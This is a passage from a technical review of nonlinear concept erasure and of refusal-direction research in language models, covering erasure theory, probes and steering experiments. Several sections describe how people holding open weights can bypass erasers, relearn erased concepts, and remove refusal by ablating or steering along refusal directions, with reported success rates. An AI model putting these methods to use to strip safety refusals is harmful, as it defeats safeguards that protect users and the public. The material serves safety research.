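LEACE made learning harder for every type of network tested, at every width and depth, although the difference for ConvNeXt in this table is within the noise. QLEACE slowed the two older designs more than LEACE did, but it backfired on ConvNeXt, which learned the edited images far more easily than the originals. In both newer designs, QLEACE at first slowed learning more than any other eraser, but after about 16 passes through the data the loss fell sharply and ended below the loss on unedited images. Backfiring also occurred in every two- and three-layer perceptron on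 another of the datasets, so it isn't limited to sophisticated networks.

The label-free version applies the same projection to every image, regardless of class. It can't add label information, but it leaves some quadratic information in place, and on images without normalised pixels it usually slowed learning less than LEACE alone did. The gradient-based version adjusts the images directly until the moments nearly match. It doesn't backfire either, but it doesn't produce an eraser that works on new examples. Quirke and Belrose recommend caution with all the quadratic methods.

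### What perfect erasure costs

An eraser that always outputs a constant makes its output independent of the concept, but it also destroys all other information in the activation. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that an output independent of the concept A can carry at most H(X|A) bits about the original activation X, where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the class is known. The bound assumes finitely many possible activations, more activations than classes, an eraser that doesn't see the label, and classes that never share an activation. With 1,024 equally likely activations split evenly between two classes, X has 10 bits of entropy, the concept accounts for one, and the output can keep at most nine. An eraser can keep all nine by pairing each activation in one class with a different activation in the other and giving each pair its own output.

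Pairing works when the classes have the same list of probabilities. When they don't, a randomised eraser with enough outputs can still reach the bound, although *Fundamental Limits* hypothesises that the condition is essential and uses a randomised eraser that falls short of the bound for such data. Suppose the activations in one class have probabilities 1/2 and 1/2, and those in the other have 3/4 and 1/4. A deterministic eraser could hide the class only by outputting a constant. A randomised one can produce three outputs with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in both classes. In the first class, it sends one activation to the first output and splits the other evenly between the second and third. In the second class, it sends the common activation to the first output with probability 2/3 and to the second with probability 1/3, and always sends the rare activation to the third. The output is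 independent of the class, but anyone who knows the class can work out which activation went in, so no other information is lost.

Perfect erasure therefore loses few bits of information, but the activations it produces may be of little use to the network, because the pairing can be arbitrary and later layers were trained on the original activations. The eraser's designer also has to know the distribution of activations in each class. Belrose and colleagues conjecture in *LEACE* that no tractable method can stop every nonlinear adversary while leaving the rest of the activation intact, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, a model could encode the concept cryptographically, and an eraser could not find it. *LEACE* also notes that erasers built on one kernel, a function that determines which nonlinear patterns the eraser targets, protect poorly against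 adversaries that use another.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham give the strongest positive result so far in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026). They train an encoder that turns an activation into a code and a decoder that reconstructs the activation from the code and the concept label. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for dependence between the code and the concept. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code can omit the concept without making the reconstruction worse. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept C, the code keeps exactly H(X|C), which is the maximum given above.

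The proof assumes that the activation is a one-to-one function of the concept and a second variable, U, which contains everything else. It also assumes that U is independent of the concept and, for the entropy results, that all values are discrete. For safety, the doubtful assumption is independence. In Simai and colleagues' toxicity data, the topic of a prompt alone predicted whether it was toxic with 71.4% accuracy, where chance was 50%. An eraser therefore has to remove some information about topic or leave some about toxicity. When they increased this kind of overlap in a simulation, the code stayed uninformative about the concept but lost more and more of the overlapping part of U.

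A weaker theorem applies when reconstruction is imperfect. Let ε be the mean squared reconstruction error, and suppose that a small change in the activation changes the recovered U by at most L times as much. Then U can be recovered from the code and the label with a mean squared error of at most L²ε. This limits how much content the code loses but not how much of the concept it leaks, since an encoder that copied the activation would reconstruct it perfectly and leak everything the activation reveals about the concept.

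Only the penalty limits leakage, and no theorem guarantees that training drives the dependence to zero. Simai and colleagues ran a statistical test of independence on 20 held-out samples from each of two datasets. With 1,000 texts per sample, the test never rejected independence. With 5,000, it rejected independence for 13 samples from one dataset and 10 from the other, while chance alone would produce about one rejection in 20. Some dependence therefore remains, and anyone who can run the model can collect enough activations to detect it.

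Usability is also a problem here. When Simai and colleagues replaced the final activations of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, with the decoder's output, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Reconstruction error alone caused this, since perplexity also rose sharply when they left the concept unchanged. A larger code reduced perplexity to 10.9. For most of their text generation, they instead added a correction to the original activation, and the guarantee for the code doesn't cover that version. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures how much useful information a nonlinear eraser loses as it removes more of the concept.

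### Why these guarantees don't bind someone who holds the weights

The theorems on linear, polynomial and unrestricted predictors all assume a model with fixed weights and limit what anyone can predict from its edited activations. If everything the model uses to produce its output passes through activations that are jointly independent of the concept, the output is also independent of the concept, whatever the later layers compute. In a transformer, joint independence has to cover every token whose activations later layers can use, which is why Simai and colleagues placed their edit after the last layer. But someone who has the weights can change them, and the theorems don't apply to the changed model's activations.

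The simplest case is an eraser that runs as a separate step. If f stands for the layers before it, r for the eraser and g for the layers after it, the released model computes g(r(f(x))) for an input x. The guarantee applies to r(f(x)). Anyone with the weights can skip r and compute g(f(x)), which is the original model, without any training or data. This works whether r is LEACE or a nonlinear eraser that achieves perfect independence. It also works if the defender used r to hide a harmfulness signal from attackers, because f(x) still contains the unedited signal.

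Even an eraser that stays in place gives little protection if the layers before it can change. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (Sharma and Khattar, 2026) proves that an attacker who can edit the earlier layers, but not the affine eraser itself, can make a concept readable again to a linear classifier after the eraser. The proof requires that the earlier layers can compute the concept and that the eraser lets through at least one direction the classifier can use. Any useful eraser meets the second condition. For example, with two classes and 512 dimensions, LEACE removes one direction and lets through 511.

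Sharma and Khattar tested this on a small image network and six pairs of harmless classes. With eight labelled examples and 2,000 unlabelled ones, the attack reached 79.8% accuracy, which is 91% of the gain over chance that the same labels gave without an eraser. It could also leave the scores of a classifier for the other eight classes unchanged, so a check of ordinary performance on those classes would not have detected it. The attack had to change the activations by 10% on average to recover 91% of the gain, and when limited to 1% it recovered only a quarter. But nobody can enforce such a limit on a downloaded model. The experiments don't cover language models, and Sharma and Khattar leave open whether nonlinear or noisy erasers would resist better.

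A developer can get rid of the separate step by folding the eraser into the weights. If the next layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix M, then

M(Px + b) = (MP)x + Mb,

so the developer can release MP and Mb and discard M. There is no longer a step to skip, and because P sends some directions to zero, MP doesn't reveal how M treated them. The concept is still available elsewhere, though. The layers before the edit produce the same x as they always did. A developer could go further and edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream, but the text itself still contains the concept. A model that can read the text well enough for other purposes has most of what it needs to compute the concept again, at another layer or in a nonlinear form.

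An adversary can also fine-tune the model to relearn the concept. Rosati and colleagues prove that removing all information about a concept doesn't guarantee that relearning it takes many steps. A one-parameter version of their construction shows why. Suppose a feature φ(x) is 1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones, and the model's output is wφ(x). Setting w = 0 makes the output constant, and therefore independent of harmfulness, but leaves φ intact for training to use. Suppose the adversary then fine-tunes w on half the squared error, with labels of 1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones. At w = 0 the derivative of the loss is −1, so a single gradient step of size 1 sets w to 1 and restores perfect prediction.

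This constructed case shows that no measurement of the information left in the output at release can guarantee slow recovery, though it doesn't show that every erased concept returns so quickly. Rosati and colleagues add that two sets of weights can compute the same function and still learn at different speeds. In their tests on a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, switching between such equivalent weights was enough to reverse which of two versions relearned hazardous biology faster.

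Sharma and Khattar also fine-tuned one block of layers in front of a frozen eraser. After ten steps, the model reached 91.7% accuracy on the erased concept, learning at about the same rate as a model with no eraser. Quirke and Belrose found that LEACE slows learning, but they erased information from the training images, so their networks never received the originals. In Sharma and Khattar's setting, as in an open-weight language model, the trainable layers receive the full input.

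A guarantee against attackers who have the model's weights would have to limit how quickly a stated set of attacks can change the model through training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes some limits of trying to provide this by making fine-tuning converge slowly, and names cryptographic methods and changes to the architecture as more promising directions.

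## Probe experiments on erased activations

Researchers use probes to measure how much information a nonlinear eraser leaves in real activations, because no theorem gives the amount. They run labelled texts through a model, erase a concept from the activations, train new classifiers (the probes) to predict the concept from the result, and test them on texts not used in training. Complete erasure would reduce the probes' accuracy to the majority-class rate, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. In Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies labelled with gender and profession, 53.7% of the texts describe men, so a gender probe with 54% accuracy has learned almost nothing. The accuracy of a separate classifier for profession shows how much useful information survived.

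Researchers have to train the probes after the edit, because a change to the activations can move a concept without removing it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the difference this makes, though for fine-tuning on harmless data rather than erasure. In the fine-tuned models that refused less, a linear probe fitted to the original model kept 38% of its separation between harmful and harmless requests at the last token before the answer, while a newly trained probe kept 67%.

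### What a failed probe shows

Earlier researchers on probing worried mostly about probes that succeed too easily. Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that probes can decode a good deal even from random features and can memorise their training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtracting its accuracy on those labels from the accuracy achieved on the real ones. The difference is called selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features.

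Selectivity matters less in a test of erasure than in a study of how a model represents grammar, because an adversary with a successful probe learns the concept whether the model represents it explicitly or the probe computes it from other information in the activations. Tests of erasure should therefore use the strongest probes available and score them on unseen texts.

A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because a different or better-trained probe might have worked. Akbari and colleagues ran into this problem while developing Obliviator, their nonlinear eraser. After they edited activations with a deep encoder, small neural networks did no better than chance at recovering the concept, but a support vector machine (a classifier that compares each new activation with stored examples) reached about 80%. When they compressed the same activations into fewer dimensions, the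 neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, which showed that the encoder had made the concept harder to learn but hadn't removed it.

Akbari and colleagues therefore also checked whether a flexible probe could fit its own training data. After Obliviator's erasure, a network with five hidden layers scored close to chance even on its training texts, which suggests that the two classes overlap. This check has a limit too, because a flexible enough classifier can separate almost any finite set of points in a high-dimensional space.

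### Protection against one kernel

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues extended the adversarial game behind R-LACE to nonlinear classifiers. A kernel measures the similarity of two activations, and each kernel corresponds to a list of features computed from an activation. For an activation with two coordinates, the features of the degree-2 polynomial kernel are weighted versions of x1², x2², x1x2, x1, x2 and a constant. The method erases the concept linearly in this larger feature space, then trains a network to produce ordinary activations with matching features.

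One test of kernel-based erasure used word vectors from which, before erasure, every kernel classifier could predict gender with more than 99% accuracy. After erasure, classifiers with the same kernel and settings as the eraser averaged 59% accuracy for the polynomial kernel, 69% for the Gaussian and 75% for the Laplace. But a polynomial classifier with different settings still reached 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used. Combining several kernels in one eraser didn't help.

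Protection doesn't transfer because another kernel, or the same kernel with other settings, computes different features. In the earlier example, x is always 1 or −1 in one class and normally distributed in the other, and the degree-2 features (x², x and a constant) have the same averages in both classes. But a Gaussian kernel provides features such as exp(−γ(x − 1)²), which measures closeness to 1. With γ = 50, this feature averages 0.50 in the first class and 0.06 in the second, which reveals the concept. With γ = 0.01, the averages are 0.9804 and 0.9805, so the feature is almost useless for detecting the concept.

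### How Obliviator works

Obliviator doesn't erase the concept from one fixed list of features. It trains an encoder to reduce a general measure of dependence between the edited activations and the concept, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n texts,

HSIC = (1/n²) Σ k(i, j) · l(i, j),

where the sum runs over all pairs of texts, k(i, j) is the similarity of their activations and l(i, j) the similarity of their labels, both after subtracting averages. The sum is large when texts with similar activations tend to share a label.

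HSIC can equivalently be defined by how strongly smooth functions of the activation covary with smooth functions of the label. In the earlier example of a narrow and a wide class with equal means, x itself doesn't covary with the class, but a smooth function that grows with |x| does. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the population value of HSIC is zero only if activation and label are independent. A sample estimate can still miss dependence that is too fine-grained for the kernel.

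Each round of Obliviator has two steps. The first trains a small encoder network to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept, while keeping the output's HSIC high with the original activations, the round's input and any available labels for a useful task. The second step searches for functions of the encoder's output that have no covariance with the concept but vary as much as possible with the information to be kept. The values of these functions become the next round's input, which makes the useful information easier for the next encoder to extract. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without these repeated steps, gender accuracy levelled off before erasure was complete.

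Removing the last few points of probe accuracy takes the longest. On BERT's activations for the biographies, lowering gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds on one graphics processor, but lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds.

### What Obliviator achieved, and at what cost

Akbari and colleagues tested each edit with ten adversaries, three runs of a neural network with two hidden layers and seven support vector machines with different settings, and reported the highest accuracy. They measured both concept accuracy and task accuracy after every round and plotted curves showing how much task accuracy was lost with each step of erasure. Besides Bias in Bios, they used two sets of tweets whose dialect labels (African-American or Standard American English) served as a proxy for race. The task was to predict sentiment in one set and whether a tweet mentions another user in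 the other.

After erasure with Obliviator, the adversaries' accuracy was close to the majority-class rate on all three datasets. With activations from a version of BERT fine-tuned for the useful task, the best earlier method left accuracy 12 points above that rate on mentions, 13 on sentiment and 14 on biographies. Without fine-tuning, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points. These results are more credible than a test with one probe because they use the best of ten adversaries. A deeper network and random forests didn't recover more. Still, nobody has proved that Obliviator's training makes the activations independent of the erased concept.

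Erasure reduced task accuracy less on activations from the newer models Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B than on those from BERT or GPT-2. When the eraser could use profession labels, profession accuracy on DeepSeek's activations fell only slightly. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to disentanglement, meaning that more capable models encode gender and profession more separately, so removing one does less damage to the other. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the two concepts are easier to separate because the newer models' activations have more dimensions (2,048 and 4,096, compared with 768).

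Erasing dialect lowered sentiment accuracy more when the sample was skewed. Akbari and colleagues varied the mix of dialects within each sentiment class, using activations from DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emoji in tweets. In the balanced sample, reducing dialect accuracy to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. In the most skewed sample, 80% of happy tweets but only 20% of sad ones were in African-American English, and sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. They attribute this to the skewed sample giving a biased estimate of the true dependence. Sentiment alone was enough to guess a tweet's dialect correctly 80% of the time in that sample, so the eraser had to remove sentiment to remove dialect.

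### Density matching and reconstruction

Linear edits can also be used for nonlinear erasure. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, train an orthogonal projection to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the distance between the classes' average positions in a kernel's feature space. For two classes and the same kernel, HSIC is proportional to the square of this distance, so their method differs from Obliviator mainly in the kind of edit. The number of dimensions the projection keeps determines how much it erases. The method works better when a version of LEACE removes the linear signal first.

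The table compares results on BERT's activations for Bias in Bios, without fine-tuning. The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the last three from Simai and colleagues, so small differences between the two sets mean little. The majority-class rate for gender is about 54%.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
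| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues' autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

Saillenfest and Lemberger used only small neural networks as probes, the kind that failed to find the concept in Akbari and colleagues' example, so density matching may have left more gender information than the table shows. Density matching also did worse on tweets, where probes still predicted dialect with 57.2% accuracy (chance is 50%) even with only 15 dimensions left. Two older nonlinear methods lowered this to 53.7% and kept more sentiment accuracy.

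Simai and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to preserving information through reconstruction instead of HSIC. An invertible change to a code keeps all its information but can change its HSIC, so maximising HSIC may favour information that suits the kernel over information that matters. Even their method must lose some information about profession when it erases gender, because the share of women differs between professions.

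### Leakage within groups

A probe run on a whole dataset can miss leakage among texts that share a task label. Suppose 80% of texts with some attribute belong to task class 1, compared with 20% of texts without it. Suppose also that the edited activations still contain a score that averages 1 point higher in class 1 than in class 0, with or without the attribute. If the attribute made no difference to the score within a class, texts with the attribute would average 0.6 points higher overall. Linear guardedness requires the overall averages to be equal, so within each class, texts with the attribute must average 0.6 points lower than texts without it. Anyone who knows the task label can use that difference to help predict the attribute.

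*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026) proves that such leakage is unavoidable whenever the attribute and the task are associated and the activations keep a linear signal for the task. Making the activations fully independent of the attribute doesn't solve the problem. For example, if the attribute and the task label are independent coin flips and the activation records only whether they match, the activation is independent of the attribute but reveals it to anyone who knows the task label.

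The study's main experiment used a medical image model's numerical representations of 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, where 0.5 is chance. After erasure with LEACE, an attacker who saw only the representations detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. Among images with the same diagnosis, an attacker still reached 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure, so the representations still leaked information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis reveals. A linear attacker reached 0.606, so much of the remaining leakage was nonlinear.

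A variant of LEACE that equalises the means within each diagnosis left about the same leakage (0.767) but did less damage. A linear classifier for collapsed lungs scored 0.907 on the original representations, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after the variant. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* also tests for leakage within groups by fitting a separate linear probe in each task class.

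Ranking can also reveal information that convex losses do not. In the earlier outlier example, the class means are equal, but the score ranks a text with the concept above one without it 99% of the time, because ranking does not depend on how far away the outlier is. But a linear probe trained to the optimum on the data used to fit the eraser would output a constant and get an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On photographs of faces, such probes scored exactly 0.5 for all 85 pairs of attributes the researchers tested. On new photographs, neural networks averaged between 0.86 and 0.90, depending on the image model.

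### From biographies to harmful requests

Most of these experiments erase gender or dialect from fixed embeddings, where each text has one vector and the model does no further computation on it. A good eraser alone is not enough for the results to carry over to harmfulness or refusal in a model that generates text.

First, the labels would have to isolate the concept. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, noticed that the requests in a standard harmful dataset all ended with a full stop, while those in a standard harmless dataset almost never did. A classifier using only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything, but an eraser fitted to the raw data could remove information about full stops and leave much of the harmfulness, for the same reason that Obliviator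 removed sentiment from the skewed tweets.

The edit would also have to cover every place where the model can read the concept. In four small chat models, Llorente-Saguer projected out the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests at the last token before the answer. The AUROC of newly fitted linear probes at that token fell by 0.19 to 0.40. But the AUROC of probes that combined activations from the whole request changed by at most 0.02, because the direction they used was about 73 degrees from the first. An embedding test with one vector per text can't detect this kind of failure.

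*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that, on two larger chat models, new probes for types of harm were still highly accurate after the previous probe's direction was removed. This is likely because a probe's direction is generally not the difference between the class means, which is also why the iterative method needed many rounds.

The model's own layers would also have to use the edited activations. Embedding tests measure usefulness by training a new classifier, which can adapt to whatever the eraser produces, unlike a language model's later layers. Obliviator changes the number of dimensions, so a language model couldn't accept its output without an added conversion step. Simai and colleagues' autoencoder avoids that problem, but they warn that reconstruction errors can build up if its output repeatedly replaces the model's activations during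 generation.

Finally, the probe's result would have to track the model's behaviour. A harm probe can't show whether a model still refuses, because harmfulness can stay detectable after refusal is gone. Llorente-Saguer compared ordinary chat models with public versions from which others had removed the refusal direction, and the AUROC for detecting harmful requests differed by no more than 0.003.

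## Intervention experiments on refusal and harm

A probe can detect information that a model doesn't use. To find out what the model does use, researchers run intervention experiments, in which they change the activations while the model runs and compare its answers with and without the change. Adding a direction to the activations (often called steering) tests whether the direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Both tests need controls, because a large push in a random direction can also change what a model writes, and refusals also disappear when the output becomes incoherent.

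### One direction in thirteen models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a refusal direction for each model by subtracting its average activation on harmless requests from its average activation on harmful ones. Refusal ablation removes the component of every activation along this direction. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark before ablation but far fewer afterward, and a separate classifier judged many of the ablated models' answers unsafe. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

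The edited models scored about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge, science and maths, but their accuracy consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA's questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes are close to topics that the models refuse to discuss.

The edit didn't always remove refusal completely. Llama-2 comes with a default system prompt that includes safety guidelines. With that prompt, the edited 70-billion-parameter version complied with only 4.4% of the harmful requests in a second benchmark, compared with 62.9% without it. Qwen 72B complied with 78 to 79% with or without a system prompt. So the edit left some mechanism for refusal intact in Llama-2. The remaining refusal gives an open-weight model little protection, because whoever runs the model also chooses the system prompt.

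Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate directions for each model and kept the one that worked best on held-out requests. Their experiments therefore show that one direction is enough to control refusal, but not that it is the only one that would work.

### Refusal ablation compared with LEACE

Refusal ablation and LEACE both start from class means. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose note in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (2024) that removing the difference between those means is enough for linear guardedness, at least at the point in the network where the means were measured.

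The guarantee doesn't extend to the rest of the model, because refusal ablation removes the same direction everywhere, while the class means differ along other directions in other layers. Concept scrubbing avoids this problem by fitting a new eraser at each layer. Refusal ablation also makes a larger edit than necessary, because it uses the orthogonal projection instead of LEACE's oblique one.

Someone who only wants to stop a model from refusing needs neither property. In preliminary experiments by Marshall and colleagues, LEACE controlled refusal no better than simple projection, and in many cases did worse.

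### What a reference point adds

Suppose that harmless requests have an average position of 5 along the refusal direction and harmful ones an average of 9. Ablation moves every activation to 0. That position has no special meaning to the model, and it is further from the harmless average than the two averages are from each other. Marshall and colleagues instead measure positions from a reference point, the harmless average. Their method, affine concept editing, replaces an activation x with

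x − p(x) + p(m_harmless) + α(m_harmful − m_harmless),

where p takes the component along the refusal direction, m is a class mean and α sets the strength. With α = 0, every activation moves to 5, and with α = 1, every activation moves to 9. Simply adding the difference in means would move harmless requests from 5 to 9 but harmful ones from 9 to 13, so the result would still depend on the request.

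Moving every activation to 5 hides no more from a linear classifier than moving it to 0, but it gives later layers a value they normally receive. LEACE instead uses the overall mean as its reference point. In this example, that would be 7 if the classes were equally common, halfway between the harmless and harmful averages. Using the overall mean may be one reason LEACE did poorly at controlling refusal.

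In tests on ten models, including Llama 3 70B, affine editing controlled refusal more predictably than addition did. The difference from ablation was clearest in an RWKV recurrent network, which lacks the attention mechanism of a transformer. Ablation made it output random characters, while affine editing produced fluent answers. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a single rotation mapped a transformer's refusal representation into the activation space of a state-space model, which also lacks attention. The representation still controlled refusal there.

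### How many directions control refusal?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for other directions. They adjusted a vector until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its other answers much. Removing these directions did less damage than removing the difference-in-means direction. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1% on TruthfulQA before any edit, 52.8% without the difference-in-means direction and 56.7% without the optimised one.

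Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for refusal cones, regions in which every direction should control refusal by itself. A cone consists of all the combinations of several perpendicular vectors with weights of zero or more. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. As the dimension rose, more of the sampled directions controlled refusal poorly, especially in smaller models.

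Removing any one of the five directions that span a five-dimensional refusal cone should be enough for an attacker to bypass refusal. This is because the edit leaves the activation's components along the perpendicular directions unchanged only at the point where it is made. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the activations in later layers also aligned less with the other.

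They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They trained several directions to pass it, and removing any one of these still suppressed refusal more than removing a random direction did. Removing several together suppressed refusal more than removing one, which suggests that the directions act on partly separate mechanisms. But the effect weakened with each new direction, and because all the directions were trained on the same target answers, they may overlap more than the test shows.

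*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different kinds of refusal share a direction. In three models, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 refusal categories, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too incomplete to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. At the strengths tested, Gemma refused 92 to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93 to 100% of those it should answer. The style of refusal varied with the direction. Some directions produced moral objections, while others produced professional disclaimers or statements that the model has no body.

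Removing the direction from a single category usually transferred poorly to a pooled test of all the categories, but removing a direction computed from a mixture of categories stopped 70 to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. Geometry explains part of this difference. If 11 directions all have cosines of 0.5 with each other, their average has a cosine of 0.74 with each of them. Removing the average leaves 45% of each direction's squared length, while removing any one direction leaves 75% of the others'. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the directions down, and found a small core of features that all the categories share, plus many features specific to one topic or style.

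They describe refusals in the safety categories as collapsing after they removed a safety direction, but removing that direction stopped only 2 to 14% of refusals in the pooled test. These findings are hard to reconcile because the pool contained many safety requests.

The newest study, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes refusals that come from safety training from refusals that a user has ordered. It defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the number of directions after which adding more gives little or no extra control, and it counts an answer as a success only if it is also coherent. For safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, the number was one, although different ways of computing the direction gave different vectors that worked about equally well. When a user instructed the model to refuse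 everything, including harmless questions, removing even five directions had little effect on Llama and made Qwen incoherent. The safety direction also had little effect on these ordered refusals, which may be related to the effect of Llama-2's system prompt.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. One direction is enough to control safety refusals in most of the models tested, and many different directions work. Refusals with other causes partly depend on something else. The evidence rules out the claim that a model has exactly one refusal direction. A defender who wanted to protect refusal by hiding it from attackers would therefore have to hide every direction that works, because an attacker needs only one.

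### Refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so a refusal can depend on the written reasoning as well as on the request. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*) tested this on four open models. They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, and five answers for each chain. In all four models, answers that followed the same chain varied less than answers that followed different chains, so the reasoning does influence refusal.

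Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 requests per model for which the outcome depended heavily on the chain of thought. They cut each chain after every sentence and let the model continue from there. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that learned to reason by imitating a larger one, the first sentence often settled the outcome. One opening sentence could lead to refusal nearly every time, while another with almost the same meaning led to compliance nearly every time. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome emerged more gradually.

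Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found a smaller role for reasoning. A linear probe on the activation at the first token of the reasoning chain predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 across four models. A probe given only the text of that token did little better than chance. They also cut chains short and sampled several answers from each. The answers almost always agreed with each other even with only the first 20% of a chain fixed. Letting the models reason changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

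The two studies measured different things. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests whose outcome depended on the chain of thought, while Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of requests, most of which had the same usual outcome with or without reasoning. A probe can also do well by distinguishing requests that a model nearly always refuses from those it nearly always answers, even if it can't predict the close cases.

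Refusal ablation works less well on reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models they tested, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and that it typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) give a reason, which is that the chain of thought also affects whether the model refuses. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, steering reversed 39% of refusals when the original chain of thought was left in place and 70% when it was deleted. When the model wrote a new chain under steering, 94% of refusals were reversed, and the new chain preserved about half of this effect after the steering stopped.

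An edit to the activations can therefore miss information in the text the model has already generated, because the model takes that text as input. This also limits erasure, since even an eraser at every layer would have to keep removing a concept that appears explicitly in the written reasoning.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track the refusal signal through models' reasoning. In reasoning models with poor safety records, the signal stayed high for most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply just before the answer. Models with better records showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

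### Harmfulness and refusal are separate

Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction by comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by examining harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, grouped by whether the model would refuse.

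Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals can't be used to distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Labeling a request harmful then required an agreeable-sounding answer. Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction switched the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

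The causal evidence for a harmfulness direction is still thin. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) repeated the test on two newer models. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it flipped 23%, but it flipped none in a repeat that matched the steering strength and used a random direction as a control. In the same study, refusal depended on harmfulness in two of four models and on broader moral content in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear.

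Other measurements also show that the two directions differ, though the size of the difference depends on the layer. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the change in activations that accompanies a refusal was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10. Harmfulness was most visible in the middle layers, and the refusal change was largest in the late ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* (2026) found the widest gap between the two directions in late layers. The paper proposes training the model to couple them, so that a jailbreak can't suppress refusal while leaving the recognition of harm intact.

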